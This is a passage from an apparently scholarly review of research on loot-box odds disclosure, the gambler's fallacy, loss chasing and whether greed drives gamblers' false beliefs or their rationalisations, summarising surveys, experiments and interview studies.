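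The players answered from memory, and most were young men recruited through gaming forums and similar channels. They also couldn't know how much they would have spent if they had never seen the odds. Someone who has always played games that publish the odds might say that the odds make no difference, even if they would have bought twice as many boxes without seeing them.

Companies can also publish odds in ways that make them easy to miss. *Gaming the system* (2021), a study of Chinese games, found that only 5.5 per cent showed the odds automatically on the screen where players buy loot boxes. Other companies put them elsewhere in the game or on a website.

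Even players who read the published odds may not learn their chance of getting the item they want from the next box. Some games give only the combined chance of getting any item in a broad category, which can include both a popular item and many that few players want. Pity timers make a single figure misleading in another way. In the game with the guarantee on the 90th box, players who keep buying after each sword need an average of 59.5 boxes to get the next one, so about 1.7 per cent of their boxes contain a sword. A company could reasonably publish either this average or the 1 per cent chance for each box before the 90th. Neither figure is correct for the 90th box, and a player who saw only 1.7 per cent would overestimate the chance in the other 89.

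Xiao and colleagues suggest that players may care more about the total they would have to spend to get what they want. Knowing that total would also help someone who doesn't understand independence. A notice that 37 per cent of players still don't have the sword after 100 boxes shows that 100 failures are common, but not that the next box is no more likely to contain it than the last.

### Hidden odds and other people's wins

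Experiments can compare what people will pay with and without full odds. In *What Drives Demand for Loot Boxes?*, Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024) asked 617 people in Britain the most they would pay for each of five lotteries. Each lottery offered a 1 per cent chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins and a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. One in six participants, chosen at random, received real money that depended on one of their answers.

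One group saw all the odds. A second saw only the combined odds of the two prizes, such as a 40 per cent chance of winning either 10 coins or 100. A third saw all the odds and the five best results from 400 earlier draws of the lottery, and the experimenters explained how they had chosen these results. The fourth saw the combined odds and the five best results.

Hiding the jackpot's odds raised the average offer by 45 per cent, showing past wins raised it by 43 per cent, and doing both doubled it. The average number of jackpots people expected in 100 draws was about 12 higher when the jackpot's odds were hidden and 17 higher when people also saw past wins. Many people apparently assumed that a win was equally likely to be 10 coins or 100.

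In the group who saw full odds and past wins, the average estimate of the chance of a jackpot rose by about 3 in 100, although the correct answer of 1 per cent was also on the screen. People following the gambler's fallacy should have lowered their estimates after seeing several jackpots. The rise looks more like a hot-hand belief, or like people taking the displayed wins as typical. But they saw a selection of past results, not a run unfolding in order, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have expected after a series of their own losses.

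People who saw only the full odds also paid too much, offering about 10 coins on average for lotteries worth 4.3 on average. Yet in 85 per cent of cases they gave exactly the right estimate for the jackpot. The other 15 per cent of offers would have had to average more than 40 coins to account for all of the overpayment, which seems unlikely. So many people probably knew the odds and still offered more than the lottery was worth. That doesn't make them irrational, because some people like having a small chance of a large prize. A player who overpays for a loot box may likewise have no false belief about the odds.

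Cordes and colleagues conclude that hidden odds and selected wins increase offers by inflating people's beliefs, because the differences between the groups largely disappeared once they controlled for people's estimates. Their follow-up experiment with 414 people complicates this explanation. They repeated the version with hidden odds and selected wins, but also told people that the two prizes were not equally likely and gave them unbiased information about the results. People's estimates of the jackpot fell significantly, but their offers were only slightly lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

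This resembles a gap between what people know and what they do, though only in group averages, because different people took part in each condition. Offers also varied so much that a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. People might also have remembered the extra information when estimating the jackpot but focused on it less when deciding what to offer.

In these experiments the experimenter chose how to present the lottery, but real buyers might be more suspicious of a company that wants their money. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* by having 401 people sell similar lotteries to 401 others. When sellers could hide the jackpot's odds or show selected wins, they used at least one of these tactics more than three quarters of the time.

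The buyers weren't suspicious enough of the seller. They offered about three times a lottery's average value when the seller showed the full odds plainly, and four to six times when the seller used one or both tactics. Even when they saw the full odds, they expected on average to win the jackpot about five times in 100, when the right answer was one. Some buyers may have been reporting how lucky they felt instead of the probability. If so, their answers didn't quite state their beliefs about the odds, and they could have known the correct ones.

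### After a disappointing box

Game companies can observe what players do after an unlucky draw, which researchers can't do with a questionnaire. Amano and Simonov had complete records of the Japanese puzzle game they studied from 2015 to 2019, covering 2.5 million players and 19.8 million openings of the boxes that contained rare characters. The game displayed the odds before each purchase.

After opening a box, players could open another or go back to the puzzles. They opened another about 68 per cent of the time, but were 1.9 percentage points less likely to do so if the character they had just drawn was one level rarer. We would expect this pattern if players thought a better character was due after a disappointing draw.

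A simpler explanation is that players who have just received a strong character want to use it. The effect was about 3.7 points among players whose existing characters were weak and 1.7 among those who already had strong ones. We would expect this difference if players open boxes to get characters they need, since a new character helps less when the player already has several just as good. The gambler's fallacy doesn't obviously explain it.

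Losing a puzzle also led players to open boxes. They were 3.8 percentage points more likely to open one after losing a stage than after winning it, a large difference given that they opened boxes after only 7.7 per cent of stages. Losing a puzzle has no bearing on what the next box will contain. So losses can make people buy more random draws without changing their beliefs about those draws, either because they are frustrated or because they need a stronger character to get past the stage.

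The heaviest spenders, 1.5 per cent of all players, behaved differently. They bought 90 per cent of the coins sold for real money. After opening one box, they opened another about 80 per cent of the time, and if they already had strong characters, the quality of the last draw made almost no difference. The estimated effect was 0.03 points, and the data make an effect larger than about 0.3 points unlikely. If most of these players had thought that a bad draw made a good one more likely, they should have opened more boxes after bad draws.

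This is evidence against the gambler's fallacy as a general explanation of heavy spending, but doesn't rule it out. Amano and Simonov looked only at the last result, but a player may feel that a prize is due only after ten or twenty failures. Some players may also have expected their luck to turn while others expected it to continue, as the roulette players in Reno seem to have done, and the two reactions would cancel out in the average.

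Amano and Simonov use a mathematical model of players' choices to estimate that almost 90 per cent of the value ordinary players got from loot boxes came from the help the characters gave them in the game. For the heaviest spenders, 97 per cent came directly from opening the boxes, which the researchers describe as a thrill. But they infer this from purchases alone, and acknowledge that the apparent taste for opening boxes could come partly from mistaken beliefs. In their model, a player who keeps paying because a rare character seems due looks the same as one who knows the odds and enjoys the suspense.

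## Greed and rationalisation in surveys and interviews

A loot-box buyer who keeps paying may think that a rare character is due, may enjoy the suspense, or may be looking for an excuse to continue. A roulette player who has lost six bets and badly wants the money may likewise think "I'm due" because they want an excuse to keep betting. If a friend asked them away from the table whether six losses make a win more likely, the same player would say no.

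This would be rationalisation, in which a player who already wants to bet, or has already bet, finds a reason to justify it. It differs from acquiescence, in which people follow an intuition they recognise as wrong.

### Which comes first

Wanting to win and believing that a win is due could be connected in several ways. One is wishful thinking, in which a player may hope for a win so strongly that it seems more likely than it is. While this lasts, the player is wrong about the odds and bets in line with that mistaken belief.

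Or the player may carry on because they want to, and think of the reason afterwards. In that case, the belief "I'm due" does not cause the bet. If the friend talked the player out of that belief, the player would find another reason to bet, such as a good feeling about the new croupier.

The false belief could also come first. Someone who already believes that losing runs must end will see a good opportunity after six losses and want to bet more. Theories of problem gambling often assume this order. *Distorted Beliefs about Luck and Skill and Their Relation to Gambling Problems* describes one that traces gamblers' false beliefs to a misunderstanding of randomness, and *Positive Illusions* argues that such beliefs could play a crucial role in loss chasing.

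Rationalisation is the only one of these accounts in which the player knows the odds while betting, though an excuse repeated often enough might become a belief. Learning about independence should make a player who bets because of a false belief less keen to bet, but a rationalising player would only need a new excuse. In several of the teaching experiments, people's beliefs became more accurate but their gambling hardly changed. That fits rationalisation, but it would also be expected if they had been gambling for fun.

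A better test would be to offer the player a seat at another wheel that has not been spun all evening. Someone who believes red is due at the first wheel should refuse, because moving would mean giving up the advantage they think they have. A player who only wants to keep gambling should move for a small payment, and may soon find reasons to favour the new wheel.

### Greed among Dutch and English gamblers

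Nobody seems to have run that test, but Weller, Zeelenberg and Summers (2025) examined whether greedy people gamble more and think about gambling differently in *Hungry Ghosts Eat Casino Chips*. They measured dispositional greed, a stable tendency to be dissatisfied with what one has and to want more, whether money, status, food or friends. People rated statements such as "I always want more" and "Actually, I am kind of greedy" from 1 to 5.

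The first study used 1,118 members of a Dutch survey panel who answered questions about greed in 2013 and about gambling in 2017. About 64 per cent had gambled in the past year, most of them only on lotteries. Among these gamblers, greedier people had tried slightly more kinds of gambling, with a correlation of 0.16. Materialism, the value people place on owning things, also correlated with the number of kinds tried, at 0.12, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for greed.

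The greed questions came four years earlier, which makes it less likely that gambling had made these people greedy, although many had presumably been buying lottery tickets long before 2013. The Dutch study included no questions about what they believed their chances were.

The second study, in England, did. The abstract gives a sample of 4,855 people, and the methods section gives 4,783 after exclusions. About 3,200 of them had gambled in the past year. These gamblers answered a version of the Gambling Related Cognitions Scale and further questions about winning and losing.

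| Gamblers' answers | Correlation with greed |
|---|---|
| Interpretive bias, such as blaming losses on bad luck | 0.40 |
| Illusion of control | 0.38 |
| Predictive control | 0.38 |
| Inability to stop | 0.37 |
| Expected benefits of gambling | 0.33 |
| It is best to double the stake after a loss | 0.37 |
| Riskier bets are the way to break even after losing | 0.36 |
| I would bet more after a loss, to break even | 0.34 |
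| Losses don't bother me much | 0.25 |
| I gamble because I worry about missing a win | 0.27 |
| I gamble to win money | 0.06 |

Greed accounts for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in the five kinds of distorted thought, which is a lot for three personality questions. But most gamblers rejected the distorted statements. The average score for predictive control, the part of the scale closest to the gambler's fallacy, was 1.89 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). If the relationship is linear, a gambler two standard deviations above the average in greed would score about 2.4, still just on the side of disagreement.

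Age explains some of the connection, since younger people were both greedier and more likely to agree with the distorted statements. Allowing for age alone would reduce the correlation between greed and predictive control from 0.38 to about 0.28. Weller and colleagues found that greed still predicted distorted thoughts after they allowed for age, other background differences and impulsiveness.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would make greed appear to be correlated with almost anything else it measures. Greedier gamblers agreed more that losses don't upset them, but they also reported more regret about their past decisions. Both could be true, since the regret questions were about life in general, but indiscriminate agreement would also produce this pattern.

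The last figure in the table does not fit well with the idea that greedy people gamble because they want the prize more. Perhaps nearly every gambler wants to win money, in which case greedy gamblers would differ little from others on this motive. Worry about missing a win was more strongly associated with greed. A person can have that worry without any mistake about probability, because the next spin after they stop playing might have won.

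The researchers measured loss chasing by asking people what they thought or would do, and had no record of their bets. Greed did not significantly predict how much people said they had spent in the past fortnight once the researchers controlled for impulsiveness and background.

### Why the survey cannot settle the order

The English participants answered everything on one occasion, so the correlations could have arisen in any of three ways. Greed may have distorted people's beliefs about their chances of winning. Greedy people may have gambled more and started making excuses for it. Or people with false beliefs may have gambled more, lost more and become dissatisfied with what they had left. Weller and colleagues had planned to test whether greed leads to distorted thoughts and these in turn to gambling, but they changed the analysis after reviewers raised concerns about drawing such conclusions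 from a one-time survey.

The predictive control part of the survey's scale asks about the gambler's fallacy, but it also covers the hot-hand belief and confidence in one's own skill. Because the published results combine these answers into one score, they don't show how many greedy gamblers thought that losses make a win more likely. Agreeing that it is best to double the stake after a loss doesn't show this belief either, since people can like a doubling system for other reasons.

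The survey contains one piece of evidence against the proposal. Greedy gamblers rejected the false belief less firmly than others did. If they adopted it only when they wanted to keep playing, they should have rejected it as firmly as anyone else when filling in a questionnaire. Their answers suggest that some of them had a lasting false belief, which may have begun as an excuse.

### Gamblers who blame greed

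For *Cognitive distortions among older adult gamblers in an Asian context*, Subramaniam, Chong and colleagues (2017) interviewed 25 current or former regular gamblers aged 60 or over in Singapore. One said they sometimes got carried away "because of the greed, feeling that I am sure going to win". By this account, greed made them feel certain of winning, but the researchers took the remark as an example of the hot-hand belief. The same person kept charts of winning lottery numbers and claimed to win regularly by studying them, so it doesn't sound as if they thought the draws were independent, even when they weren't betting.

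Another interviewee described the thought that a win was coming as a temptation from "the devil behind my back", who said "your luck is coming. Give another try." At about five o'clock on every draw day, this person felt a strong urge to buy lottery tickets. They feared that their favourite number would come up if they didn't buy it, and they took a plant flowering at home at Chinese New Year as a sign of luck. The urge came at regular times while the reasons varied, which would fit rationalisation, but would also fit a superstitious person who sincerely believed every reason.

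Five of the 25 players expressed the gambler's fallacy, and 11 described chasing losses. One of those 11 blamed desperation, saying that people who are losing stop thinking straight. This player talked about wanting the money back and did not predict that a win was near.

None of the 25 participants volunteered that their beliefs were distorted, but the interviewer did not ask, so we don't know how many would have rejected those beliefs on reflection. Clinicians at an addiction centre had referred some of them, and these participants may have learned there to describe their gambling in terms of greed and temptation.

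Gerle, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people with gambling problems in Sweden for *I want control and I imagine I have it*. The speaker in the title wants control, believes they have it, and admits that the belief is imaginary. The title is only about control, though, and someone can stop believing they control a roulette wheel while still thinking that a win is due.

Other gamblers say that money is not their main reason for gambling. *What to target in cognitive behavioral treatment for gambling disorder* describes the anthropologist Natasha Schüll's interviews with members of a self-help group for gamblers. They played down winning and talked about "the zone", a trancelike state in which everyday worries fade. *Chasing among older-aged gamblers* found that anxiety and depression were associated with the decision to chase losses. People who gamble for relief may also want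 an excuse to continue, but their motive would not be greed.

Interviews like these depend on memory. Krébesz and colleagues instead studied remarks made during play, which are closer to the decision. They compared slot-machine players who had a big win early in the session with players who had one late. The late winners lost heavily at first and voiced more distorted thoughts. The researchers suggest that the losses caused cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, and that the players relieved it by rationalising.

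That would mean the reasons came after the losses, as rationalisation requires. But the experiment had only 14 participants, playing for imaginary credits. People who commit the gambler's fallacy in good faith would also think a win was due after a losing run, so the group that lost first had more occasions to say so.

### Chasing losses at known odds

*Winning and losing in online gambling* distinguishes chasing losses within a session from returning on another day to recover the money. It notes that many researchers treat loss chasing as a defining feature of gambling disorder. Loss chasing needn't involve greed in Weller and colleagues' sense, because a person who was content with what they had may chase a loss just to get it back.

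People can raise their stakes during a losing streak without holding a false belief. *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'* uses prospect theory to explain why stakes rose during these streaks but confidence did not. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

Suppose that a gain of x dollars feels worth √x to a player and a loss of x dollars feels like −2√x. At the start of the evening, an even chance of winning or losing $100 has an average value of

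½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5

so the player turns it down. Now suppose the player has already lost $100, which feels like −20. The same bet would bring them back to zero or put them $200 down, and its average value is

½ × 0 − ½ × 28.3 ≈ −14

This is better than −20, so the player takes the bet. They give themselves an even chance throughout.

The economists Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) found in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* that people often don't foresee that they will keep gambling after losses, or don't manage to prevent it. They offered participants a series of fair 50/50 gambles, told them the odds, and asked some of them to set limits in advance. More than 80 per cent of the plans were to stop sooner after losing than after winning, and the average limit on gains was over three times the limit on losses. But people who played without binding limits were more likely to stop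 when they were ahead than when they were behind. Most participants who set limits they could ignore departed from their plans in the same way.

This resembles the difference between the player at breakfast and the player at the table, here in a game with known odds. Heimer and colleagues explain it with a version of prospect theory in which losing changes how people value the next gamble without changing what they know about it. The participants who ignored their limits may have told themselves that a win was due, but the theory can explain their behaviour even if they didn't. Because the gambles were fair, playing on did not reduce their expected winnings.

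The researchers found a similar reversal among 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that required a limit on gains and a limit on losses for every trade. Customers who were losing tended to move the loss limit further away. This is less useful evidence about people who know that outcomes are independent, because a currency trader can have a reason, good or bad, to expect a price to recover.

In earlier experiments by Alex Imas, one of the same researchers, people took more risk after losses they had not yet paid, but less once they had handed over the money. This suggests that the extra risk-taking didn't come from a belief that a win was due, since paying doesn't change the run of losses and so wouldn't be expected to change that belief.

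### Wanting a card to come up

Unlike surveys, experiments on wishful thinking can directly vary which outcome people want. In *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010), 15 students guessed which of two marks would be on a card drawn from a deck of ten. With some decks, they would win a dollar if a particular mark was drawn, and with others they would lose a dollar, whatever they had guessed. They also earned 25 cents for each correct guess, so they could expect to earn the most by guessing the more common mark, regardless of which one they wanted.

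The students guessed the mark 69 per cent of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50 per cent when it was worth nothing and 38 per cent when it would cost them one. The effect was largest for decks with five cards of each kind, where both guesses were equally good.

When Windschitl and colleagues had other students rate how likely each mark was, desire had almost no effect on the answers. The average rating was 53 per cent for a mark that would win a dollar and 48 per cent for one that would lose a dollar, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier review, Krizan and Windschitl (2007), *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, had found the same contrast. Desire affected guesses in all 12 experiments of this type, but across studies of chance events it had practically no overall effect on judgements of likelihood. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports in its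 title an "unsuccessful" search for a motivational bias.

Windschitl and colleagues conclude that people know the odds and guess optimistically when a guess seems arbitrary. Results from trivia questions supported this. Wanting an answer to be right had little effect on people's answers to questions they knew something about, such as whether a blue whale is louder than a lion. It had a clear effect on their answers to questions they knew nothing about, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp.

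In the last experiment, 44 students gave two answers about each card, a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch". The dollar raised their hunches but did not significantly affect their assessments. This is the best evidence that wanting an outcome can strengthen someone's hunch that it will happen while their stated odds stay correct. Still, the students were told that the two answers could differ, and nothing depended on either answer. They also saw no results until the end, so no card could seem due.

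Fear may distort perception more than greed does. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) had people identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising those patterns, especially when they were ambiguous, but the bias disappeared when people stood to win money instead. A gambler facing a large loss may therefore be more prone to wishful thinking than one hoping for a large win. However, the odds at a roulette table are much less ambiguous than a blurred pattern.

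### Streaks with nothing to win

In the card experiments, the researchers decided which mark would pay, whereas a roulette player decides this by choosing a colour. Red and black pay the same, so someone who cares only about the money has no reason to hope for red until they have bet on it. Greed can explain why a player wants another spin, but not why red looks like the better choice after six blacks.

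People also expect streaks to end when there is no prize at all. In a hypothetical bet, most of Farmer and colleagues' participants chose tails after five heads. Benjamin and colleagues paid students for accurate estimates about simulated coin flips, so the students gained nothing if heads became rarer, but many still thought it did. In *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, the fallacy was about as strong when a correct guess only prevented a loss as when it earned money.

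So players can feel that red is due without being greedy. Greed could still affect how they act on that feeling, particularly when they decide whether to raise the stake or stay for another hour. A player who wants an excuse to keep betting after a losing run could use the feeling as one.

After a winning run, the same player would need a different excuse to continue, such as being on a roll, because a sincere belief that luck evens out should make them wary of betting after several wins. If a gambler regularly says "I'm due" after losses and "I'm hot" after wins, and bets again each time, rationalisation becomes a more plausible explanation. But a person can also sincerely believe both that roulette results even out and that people have lucky days, as many of the roulette players in Reno may have.
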